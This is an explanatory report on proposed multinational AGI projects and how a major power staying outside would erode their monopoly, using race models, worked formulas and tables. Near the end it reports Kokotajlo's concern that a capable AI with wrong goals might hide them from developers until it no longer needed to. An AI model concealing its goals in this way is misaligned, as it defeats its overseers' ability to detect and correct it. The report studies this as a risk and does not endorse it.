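# When a Major Power Stays Outside a Multinational AGI Project

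## What is a multinational AGI project, and why does it matter who stays outside?

A multinational AGI project would be a single effort, jointly owned and overseen by several governments, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work humans do. The governments would ban comparable work elsewhere on their territory. Such projects have so far only been proposed, mainly out of fear that companies and states racing one another will build very powerful AI before anyone has learned to control it.

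They worry less about AGI itself than about what might follow. An AI that can do all human work can also do AI research, so progress could then speed up enormously. This speed-up, called an intelligence explosion, could end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether that goes well depends heavily on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence. Alignment counts as hard if it takes many years of work or many attempts. A developer would then need time, which it has only if it is comfortably ahead. A developer's lead is its distance ahead of the next developer, usually measured in months.

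States could cooperate on AGI to very different degrees. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, describes options ranging from shared safety standards, limits on computing power, and verification (checking that other states keep an agreement) to a single international project and a global moratorium. A moratorium, now usually called a halt, is an agreement under which nobody, including the signatories jointly, develops AI beyond a set limit. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft of one. Among companies, OpenAI has made a milder proposal. Its *Built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, though developers would remain separate.

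A holdout is a state that stays outside a project or a halt and could develop advanced AI itself or host those who do. A country with few chips and no AI industry can stay outside without much consequence, but a major power's absence matters more. At present, this chiefly concerns the United States, which leads the field, and China, which is second.

### MAGIC

In its purest form, a multinational AGI project would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe such a project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Its member states would enforce a global moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else.

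The proposal sets its limits by compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI, measured in chips or operations (FLOP). Compute is practical to regulate because it is physical and easy to detect, unlike algorithms and data, and cloud providers already track the size of the training runs they host. Above a lower threshold, a developer must report to its national regulator and submit to audits. Above a higher one, training is illegal by default. The limit suggested in 2023 was 10^24 operations, above which cloud providers should block a training run, and it was expected to fall as better algorithms got more capability from the same hardware. Members would also control exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that had not signed.

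The consortium would work slowly on purpose. Its researchers would begin with systems about as capable as the best existing ones and try to build versions that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to somewhat more capable systems. Otherwise, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific, such as medical discoveries, and all member states would share them.

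Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced development could first pass national moratoriums, which would then lead to a treaty. They see the United States and China as possible champions of the project, and note that wider participation makes the moratorium more effective. In 2023 they described their aim as careful stewardship, not absolute prohibition. Miotti, one of the three, has since emphasized prohibition. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now without waiting for another warning shot.

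### Intelsat for AGI

The second proposal starts from political feasibility. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by the research organisation Forethought, models its project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its bar for AGI is slightly higher than the one above, since the AI must also do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise.

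Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply chain for advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. It would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China in that role.

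Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, and latecomers can buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies that buy shares get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can settle them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include which goals to align the AI to, when to deploy it, and whether to reject an applicant that is willing to pay and obey the rules.

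The United States cannot pass a major decision by itself, but with more than a third of the votes it can block any of them. A latecomer that bought every share on offer would hold 23% plus a small part of the reserve, and could not block anything on its own. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) acknowledges that the United States would control day-to-day decisions and that the other members would have real influence over only a few decisions.

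Parts of the project's design are meant to restrain the United States. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the kill switches. According to the footnotes, the author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it, partly because an intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be muted and partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

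### Both plans rest on a monopoly

The two designs differ in tone and membership, but both depend on the project having a monopoly, or something close to one. A project has a monopoly when no one outside it is developing frontier AI.

Exclusivity is the first of MAGIC's four defining features. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that adopts the consortium as one of its measures, explains that MAGIC could do its research without getting locked into a race because a global cap on compute would hold everyone else back. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed MAGIC, write in their remarks on limitations that safer designs carry a "safety tax", a loss of capability, so unsafe systems will win out in a competitive environment. They add in a footnote that the safer approaches they have in mind cannot compete with today's opaque models when those models get more compute. By their account, then,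 MAGIC would be badly placed against a serious rival because it would have chosen the slower technology.

Among the features a project should have, Forethought ranks a monopoly, at least a short-term one, right after political feasibility. A monopoly would give the project time to pause during an intelligence explosion, when Forethought thinks even a few months could be very valuable. It would also let the project hold back the most dangerous uses of AI and make the model weights easier to guard. Members would therefore agree to end all frontier training outside the project, and countries that stayed out but also stopped frontier training would get a share of the benefits.

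Forethought's monopoly is looser than MAGIC's, however, because it can be "de facto". The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put it decisively ahead of any competition. If the ban does not cover everyone, a very long lead might provide some of the same protection.

The note also compares the plan with a project under the United Nations. A coalition of democracies would be easier to set up and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian states. Forethought lists as a drawback that it is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". The note covers this in one table entry, which seems too little for something that could remove the monopoly on which most of the expected gains depend. Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), discusses the danger at more length. It argues that if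 outsiders believe the first AGI project will govern the world, they may steal its model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack its facilities.

### Why build anything at all?

If the danger is that someone builds superintelligence too early, halting development seems a more direct remedy than a joint project. Supporters of a joint project have three replies, some stronger than others.

One argument for a project over a halt is that a halt postpones the benefits of advanced AI. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a rough way to weigh that delay in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even on the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would eliminate both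 risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points, counting the survival of civilisation, or about 1 percentage point, counting the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The lost benefits are therefore a reason to avoid a very long halt, but hardly a reason to avoid a short one.

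Supporters also point out that a project gives states a reason to join. Members of Intelsat for AGI would get profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips, whereas a halt would offer them safety but require them to give something up. Carlsmith likewise expects states to be less likely to adopt restraints without a serious plan for approving further development. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a global project would need a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination and could become powerful compared with any one of its members. States might therefore hesitate to create one, whatever dividends it paid.

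The most interesting reply is that a project can choose when to pause. Forethought acknowledges that very large training runs would bring AGI sooner, but would gladly accept this if developers could halt at the dangerous points and resume when ready. It reasons that a pause is more useful once AI systems can do research themselves, because far more labour will then be available for safety work than when only human researchers can do it. Carlsmith similarly prefers restraint in stages, with a standard to meet before each step and alignment research on real systems between steps. This argument is weak if AI systems able to do useful safety research will already be too dangerous to trust.

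A multinational project can also follow a halt. Finke considers creating a joint global project as one possible condition for lifting a halt, because a unified project could balance development against safety research in a way that competitors cannot. Everyone outside the project would remain under the halt's original limits, so this project would also have a monopoly.

### The challenge

All of this invites an objection, and it is simple enough to set out as an argument:

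1. A multinational project is safer than a race because it can go slowly.
2. It can go slowly only if nobody else is close behind.
3. A capable holdout is close behind.
4. So the project must hurry, or lose.

The first premise follows from the view that safety takes time. How much it matters depends on how hard alignment is, because a project that needs only a few weeks of caution gains little from being able to take years.

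For the second, the relevant idea is what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A developer that is ahead can slow down to work on safety without falling behind, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If making the next system safe takes T months and the lead is L months, the project can finish the work without falling behind when T is no greater than L. Whether a rival one year behind is dangerously close therefore depends on T. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer and that they could not slow down unilaterally. They have commercial reasons to say they cannot slow down alone, but the inequality also implies this for a firm with a small lead.

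The third premise is empirical and could change. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI is gloomier about the plan of racing ahead of China, which he thinks leaves roughly a couple of months for all the safety problems. Neither estimate is for a multinational project. Pooling the chips and talent of several countries might lengthen the lead. Forethought hopes it would, but also lists the possibility that a more bureaucratic project falls behind its competitors.

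The conclusion depends on these premises, and each fails in some cases. The next two sections cover how a single rival would force the project to hurry, and what advantages over an ordinary race remain if it does (premises 1 and 2). The report then covers how far behind a holdout must be before the project can ignore it (premises 2 and 3). Premise 3 also assumes that a capable state stays out and that nobody can hold it back. The sections on motives for refusal, earlier joint projects and bans, and pressure from members cover whether these assumptions hold. The last part applies the same argument to a halt in AGI development.

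## How does one outside power turn the project into a competitor in a race?

A single outside power changes the project's choices because it might finish first. To stay ahead, the project has to give up some of the caution that was the reason for creating it. How much it gives up depends on how far behind the rival is and how much the rival would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both factors in a simple game. The game covers AI developers in general, but the project and the outside power can be treated as two of its teams.

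### Racing to the Precipice

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winner's s, and the probability that it causes a disaster is 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival succeeds. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Despite the name, a state can have high enmity without hating anyone, as long as it expects the winner to dominate it.

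Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower has to make up the whole of D by skipping precautions, so it can overtake only with a safety level just under s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − D to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of that success to the follower. The follower stays behind if

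s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

This matches the result in the paper, which gives the formula without the steps. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a limiting case of a more general model. It also gives the follower's safety level, which is (1 − e) × D/e when the leader falls short of complete safety. At that level the follower's score equals the leader's, so the leader cannot ease off in the race.

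For example, let D = 0.2 and e = 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. It would do so, because overtaking would be worth about 0.4 to it and staying behind only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When the leader's safety is 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. These values of D and e, like all those below, are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either quantity.

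D measures the lead on the scale that capability and safety share, not in months, so D = 0.2 means that the lead is a fifth of the capability a team gives up to be completely safe. If complete safety takes T months, the lead is L months, and safety rises evenly with the time spent on it, then D = L/T. At e = 1, the leader can be completely safe only if L is at least T, which is the previous section's condition for burning a lead. With less enmity, the leader needs only L ≥ eT, because a follower that can accept losing will not take extreme risks to avoid it.

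### The project and one holdout

The derivation uses only the follower's enmity. The paper gives every team the same enmity, e, but if teams differed, the holdout's fear of losing would limit the project's caution much more than the project's own feelings about losing would.

Pooling chips and talent should increase D, but it may also increase enmity, e. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can be high because the states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would damage the loser's security whoever won. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A holdout facing a bloc of nine countries, most of them American allies, might have both reasons for enmity.

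| Illustration | Lead D | Holdout's enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country ahead of a rival | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Joint project, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Joint project, holdout more afraid | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| The same project after a theft | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 89% |

In the third row, the project is less safe than the single country it replaced, even though it increased the lead by half. In general, pooling helps if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Here the break-even enmity is 0.75. Since enmity cannot exceed 1 in this model, a project that more than doubled the lead, from 0.2 to above 0.4, would be safer no matter how frightened the holdout became.

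We can only guess whether a project would frighten a holdout more. A treaty that gave other governments a veto over American decisions might reassure it. Forethought's plan offers countries that stop frontier training a share of the benefits and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms make losing the race more bearable for a state that accepts them. But a state that keeps training frontier models gets neither and is also shut out of AI-related trade. This penalty gives it a reason to stop, but also a stronger reason to win if it continues.

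Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects as a way to reduce enmity, and recommend mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Both points hold for the teams that merge, but in their model the risk stays high if even one team remains outside. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, and those capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit µ, the average chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), where e is the level of enmity and µ is no larger than e. Setting µ and e to 1 gives 91% for ten teams, 83% for five and 67% for two. A team with no rival would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing from haste. Going from five teams to two therefore lowers the risk by 17 percentage points, and removing the last rival lowers it by the remaining 67.

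The estimate of zero risk for a lone team is too optimistic, since complete safety may be unattainable however long a project works at it. A pooled project would also presumably have a larger lead than a random draw would give it. Still, the comparison supports the premise that most of the benefit comes from a monopoly, so a project that absorbs every developer except one gets only a small part of the benefit after doing most of the diplomatic work.

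### Luck, secrecy and the loser's experiments

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Because research is less predictable than that, Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use a probability of winning that rises with a state's advantage in score. They call the steepness of that rise decisiveness. If luck matters a great deal, skipping precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states do less of it. Risk therefore tends to be highest when the remaining steps are clear and small differences in speed settle the result. That may describe the last stretch before AGI better than the years leading up to it.

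The later model also revises a surprising conclusion of the earlier paper about how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. In the two more realistic cases, teams know either only their own capability or everyone's. Which of these was safer varied, but at maximum enmity, shared knowledge was more dangerous. In the later model, shared knowledge is safer unless the race is highly decisive. With shared knowledge, a team far behind can see that competing is futile, but two close rivals can also see that they are close.

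Not knowing how far along a rival is can be dangerous. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A multinational project could make the same mistake about a secretive holdout, and give up safety to stay ahead of a rival that was far behind.

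The third change matters most for a project. The original model counts only the winner's precautions, which assumes the losing side did nothing dangerous before it lost. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests contribute up to half of the overall risk. Both sides then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This assumption seems more realistic for a holdout running its own large experiments. It means the project can stay ahead throughout and still suffer a disaster it did not cause.

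### A rival that falls behind may become more reckless

Under the formula D/e, a wider lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different result with a model in which states learn over time, so a state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands it better. A follower that has drawn level with the leader has a fair chance of winning even if it waits. A follower that is further behind will probably lose if it waits, so it deploys early despite the risk if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a chance. A follower with no realistic chance gives up. The dangerous rival is therefore one that is behind but still able to win. The leader may take more risks too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

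A little behavioural evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were lagging, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment used a stylised game, and its players did not have intelligence services or elections to worry about as governments do, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it would be between states.

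A modest increase in the project's lead could be the worst kind. Before the members pool their resources, a strong rival might be nearly level and able to be fairly patient. Afterwards, it might be just far enough behind to be desperate. This happens only when enmity is high. When enmity is moderate, the follower holds back until it catches up, so the usual intuition that close races are more dangerous still holds.

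### Must the leader hurry at all?

The project could go slowly and accept a lower chance of winning, and this could be the right choice by its own standards. The previous section's argument that the project must hurry or lose leaves out this possibility.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, luck plays a small part, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. Under their formulas, the leader then does best to pause, even if its rival races, once it considers losing control about as bad as a safe win is good. The follower keeps racing until it considers losing control about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between those values,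 the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". Pausing while the follower races lowers the leader's chance of winning from 90% to about 67%, but the leader still prefers it to racing.

For two evenly matched states, the leader's threshold is almost nine, not one. A project therefore has some freedom to act responsibly when its lead is comfortable, but practically none when its lead is narrow.

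Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two firms racing against a safety threshold that advances at a fixed speed. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is beyond the threshold. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the more restrained of their two main equilibria, the leader goes some distance past the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. The follower never pauses while it is behind. This restraint is possible only if the risk of disaster is high enough, and it is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities. So a holdout need not force the project to race continuously, but the project can pause at most until the holdout catches up.

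The follower does little in return for this restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories and finds that when one alone slows to the pace that would suit all three, the other two slow only part of the way to that pace. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the laboratories take 18 months to pass through the most dangerous period if they race and 69 months under a common rule.

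One might hope that a sufficiently frightening technology would restrain the holdout as well. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for this with two equal countries. Let x be the chance that a country developing at a normal pace still beats one that accelerates, A − B the difference in value between coming first and coming second, and c the cost that acceleration imposes on both. Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

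(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint becomes stable. But mutual acceleration is still stable, so each country will hold back only if it believes the other will.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about a race already under way. A catastrophe would ruin both sides no matter who caused it, so the loss appears in a state's payoffs both for deploying first and for waiting, and cancels out when the state compares them. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters nobody. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the follower faces the same danger whatever it does. That assumption fails in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader is the safer developer, so a follower lowers its own risk by staying behind. Tan's result fits a holdout that thinks the project is as careless as the holdout itself.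 A project that could prove its caution would therefore give the holdout a reason to hold back, though proving it would mean revealing much about what the project is building.

### Committees and thieves

All these models assume that a leader can use its whole lead to improve safety. An organisation run by several governments may spend part of it arguing. In Forethought's draft treaty, the decisions that the United States cannot make alone include deployment, which company builds the AI, and the policy for scaling up responsibly. Decrypting the model weights requires the consent of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine governments. If the lead is twelve months and such decisions take up three, the project loses a quarter of its time for safety work.

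Slow committees have some benefit, because a body that struggles to agree on deployment will not deploy on impulse. But the slowness mainly restrains the use of finished models, while the holdout's progress also puts pressure on training.

Theft is worse, because it can erase in a day an advantage that took years of pooling to build. A holdout that steals the project's model weights gains much of the project's capability without doing the research. In the table above, a theft that reduces D from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the project's safety from 0.33 to 0.11. Spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

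Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a merger of Western AI developers, which is narrower than a multinational project but raises the same security problem. A single project could afford better security than several smaller ones, but it would also be a more attractive target and might provoke heavier attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. If it were big enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. In its later plan for an international project, Forethought acknowledges that having more actors could make security harder still. Nobody knows whether these effects would make a single project more or less secure overall. Even without a theft, the project has to discount its lead for the possibility of one. A one-year lead with a one-in-three chance that the rival steals everything is worth eight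 months on average, and the project may not find out until late whether a theft has happened.

Politics can also take away a project's freedom to pause. Forethought points out that if the founders justified the expense by the need to beat a rival, they may find it harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if their lead is larger than it would otherwise have been. This would undermine the purpose of the lead, which is to give the project room to slow down.

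### Buying a lead by going faster

Forethought's plan for training runs three or ten times larger would bring AGI sooner but give the project room to pause. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much lead the extra computing power provides and how the holdout responds.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the project's lead over the holdout. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute spent on research, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. If the project and the holdout enter this period together and the project has three times as much research compute, the project finishes in about 12.5 months by Gan's formula, about 5.5 months ahead of the holdout. With ten times as much, it finishes in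 about 8 months, about 10 months ahead.

If the holdout does not respond, this works reasonably well. The project can stop near the end, spend its whole lead on safety, and finish no later than the holdout would have. This puts its spare months where they are most useful, because Gan places three quarters of the total hazard in the second half of the capability gain, which takes only the last three months at full speed.

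If the holdout also triples its compute, the lead disappears and both finish 5.5 months sooner. The project would have paid for larger training runs without getting ahead of its rival, and it would have less time for safety research. In Gan's calibration, each additional month of that research reduces the remaining danger by about 8%.

In 2024, Forethought's best guess was that merging Western developers would prompt China to accelerate and try harder to steal model weights, probably intensifying the race between the two countries. It was very unsure, and noted that China might lack the chips to keep up. The later plan relies on that uncertainty resolving in the project's favour. A bloc that controls the supply of advanced chips is more likely to stay ahead than a country that merely spends more, because the holdout cannot match the bloc without chips.

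Cost also limits the project's ability to gain a lead through larger training runs. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, on current trends. A run ten times larger would cost ten trillion, and Forethought acknowledges that even one trillion might be politically difficult. A project that wanted to buy a lead this way would have to do it soon, before training runs become that expensive.

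### Does a large enough lead end the race?

Supporters of the project can reply that all this describes a narrow lead, and that a very large one would make the holdout give up. This is true in the 2013 model, where the leader chooses complete safety and the follower has no interest in competing once D is at least as large as e.

But the required lead is long. At e = 0.9, it is 90% of the time that complete safety takes, which means nearly 22 months if that time is two years and nine years if it is ten. Extra compute alone cannot provide this lead. In Gan's model, the holdout finishes in 18 months at full speed, so even an infinitely fast project would gain at most 18 months on it, on top of any head start. The project therefore needs an easy alignment problem, a holdout that does not greatly fear losing, or some way to slow the holdout down.

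Stafford and colleagues do not model a follower that gives up altogether, but they expect that in a race where the follower could, corner-cutting would be most intense when it was about to drop out, because a little more risk could then make the most difference. A project that gradually built a lead large enough to make the holdout give up would pass through that point, and might stay there for some time if the holdout kept pace.

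In most of these models, the race ends when somebody builds the AI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the loser might still build its own, which would change both sides' choices and the total risk. It is disputed whether the first AGI would enable its owner to prevent this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this question as a key issue, and warns that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers.

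The project has a problem whether or not the first AGI gives its owner the power to stop everyone else. If it does, a sufficient lead would end the race, but the holdout would know this in advance, so its e would be close to 1 and the project would need the longest possible lead to be safe. If it doesn't, losing is more bearable and the holdout has less reason to be reckless, but it will still be training its own system to its own safety standard after the project has won.

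## What is left of the case for the project while a rival keeps developing?

A capable holdout removes only part of what a joint project offers. Forethought thinks most of the gains come from a monopoly on AGI and from limits that keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Of these, only the monopoly depends on what outsiders do. The project does not strictly need a monopoly to reduce the number of competing developers, pool safety research or share benefits, but it does need one to be free to pause or to leave dangerous uses of AI undeveloped.

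### What a holdout takes away

The biggest loss is the freedom to pause, since the project can now stop only until its rival catches up. That may take somewhat longer than the lead itself, because a rival that learns from the project would slow down too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview). If half of a rival's progress came from copying, a seven-month lead would allow a pause of about fourteen months. That estimate is generous, since the rival could keep copying for a while from what the project had already released.

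A monopolist can also decline to build AI-designed weapons, knowing that nobody else can build them. If a holdout might build them, the project's members have to think about their defences. Thomas Larsen points out in *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of suggestions for further research, that even two powers that had agreed to slow down would face this problem. If they ban AI superweapons, a country that cheats could gain a military advantage, and if they don't, the arms race could destroy the planet. A project with an open holdout has no such agreement to rely on. But Forethought expects a larger lead to ease the pressure to develop dangerous military applications, so a project that is well ahead would keep some freedom to decline them.

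### What remains

Merging developers still helps, because a leader that absorbs its nearest competitors only has to stay ahead of the closest one left. Suppose a company is one month ahead of another company in the coalition and seven months ahead of the holdout. It can pause for one month on its own before it loses first place, or for seven months if the two companies merge.

The real figures may be similar. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide to the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, reports that the group predicted in 2025 a gap of three to nine months between leading laboratories, and later found that it was closer to zero to two. Finke estimated the American lead over China at about seven months. A merger could therefore allow several months of caution without China's consent.

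However, a purely American merger would recover most of it. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If every country except China pooled its compute with the United States, the compute advantage over China would rise from 5 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. By Gan's square-root rule, that would increase speed by at most about 6%. Allies would contribute more through their researchers and their place in the chip supply chain than through the chips they own.

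The case for the project as a check on any one government seems to hold up better, at least on paper. Votes, split model weights and kill switches would constrain Washington whether or not Beijing was still training models. But a government might set these checks aside in an emergency, and a rival close behind would give it a good excuse to declare one. Kokotajlo has a more basic objection because he opposes any monopoly on AI. He does not want a few company heads, or one president, to control "giant armies of supergeniuses". His remedy is to have many developers working slowly and in the open. Someone who shares his worry might welcome a holdout as a partial check on the project, but two secretive blocs in a race would be a poor substitute for what he proposes.

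The members and the countries that had stopped frontier training would also still share the benefits, but this scenario assumes that the holdout has refused that offer. Excluding it could make matters worse, even if the project never threatened anyone. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates how quickly unequal growth could compound once AI drives the economy. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain a further ninefold advantage within ten years, enough for the United States to crush China easily. A government that expected to fall behind like this would have reason to keep racing.

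### If the first system decides

A short formula helps to show how much these losses matter. Suppose that the first AGI settles the outcome for everyone. Let w be the chance that the project finishes first, p the chance that the project's system is safe, and h the chance that the holdout's system is safe. Then

chance of a safe outcome = w × p + (1 − w) × h.

The numbers that follow are invented. A project with a monopoly is certain to finish first, so w = 1, and since it can take its time, let p = 0.8. The chance of a safe outcome is then 0.8. Now add a less careful holdout, with h = 0.3. The project hurries, which lowers p to 0.5, and it finishes first seven times in ten:

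0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44.

The holdout lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 0.80 to 0.44, mostly because it makes the project hurry. Haste accounts for 0.30 of the loss, since a hurried project would have only a 0.5 chance of a safe outcome even if it were certain to finish first. The possibility that the holdout wins accounts for the other 0.06.

On these numbers, hurrying is a bad choice if the project has any real alternative. A project that kept p at 0.8 would do better than 0.44 as long as its chance of finishing first stayed above 28%. Some members might think a world run by the holdout's safe AGI was no better than a disaster, which sets h to 0. By their standards, the hurried project scores 0.35, and a patient one does better if its chance of finishing first is at least 44%. The leader in the model by Roussel and colleagues makes the same trade when it pauses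 while its rival races. But if safety work takes several years and the lead is seven months, a patient project's chance of finishing first is close to zero unless the holdout runs into trouble.

The formula also applies to the project's decision about whether to publish its safety research. Suppose it publishes a method that raises h from 0.3 to 0.4. With w still at 0.7, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.44 to 0.47. The publication might help the holdout catch up, but if the project's own safety stayed the same, w would have to fall to 0.4 to cancel the gain. In practice, a narrower lead would also make the project hurry more, so a smaller fall in w would be enough to cancel it. Even so, there is a good case for sharing safety methods with a rival when the methods reveal little about how to build more capable systems.

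This changes if the first AGI does not stop the second from doing harm. When both sides build one and either system could cause a catastrophe, both have to be safe. If the project's system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and the holdout's has an independent 0.3 chance, the chance that both are safe is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A patient project would raise it only to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and a perfect one only to 0.3. The project would then gain more by making the holdout's system safer than by improving its own, which is already decent.

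### Why the loss is worst when alignment is hard

A seven-month lead leaves time for a few weeks of safety work, but not for several years of it. The table shows the difference with another set of invented numbers, again with w = 0.7.

| Alignment | Monopoly | Hurried project | Holdout | Overall, with a rival | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
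| Hard | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Kokotajlo expects alignment to be hard in this sense, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he gives several reasons why a few months would probably not be enough. A very capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, so developers could not just fix each problem as it appeared. They might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures can also take time, for example by using up compute and so slowing training. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem alone in ten years. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. A project would first have to build those researchers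 and establish that it could trust them, and a rival's progress would put it under the most pressure during this stage.

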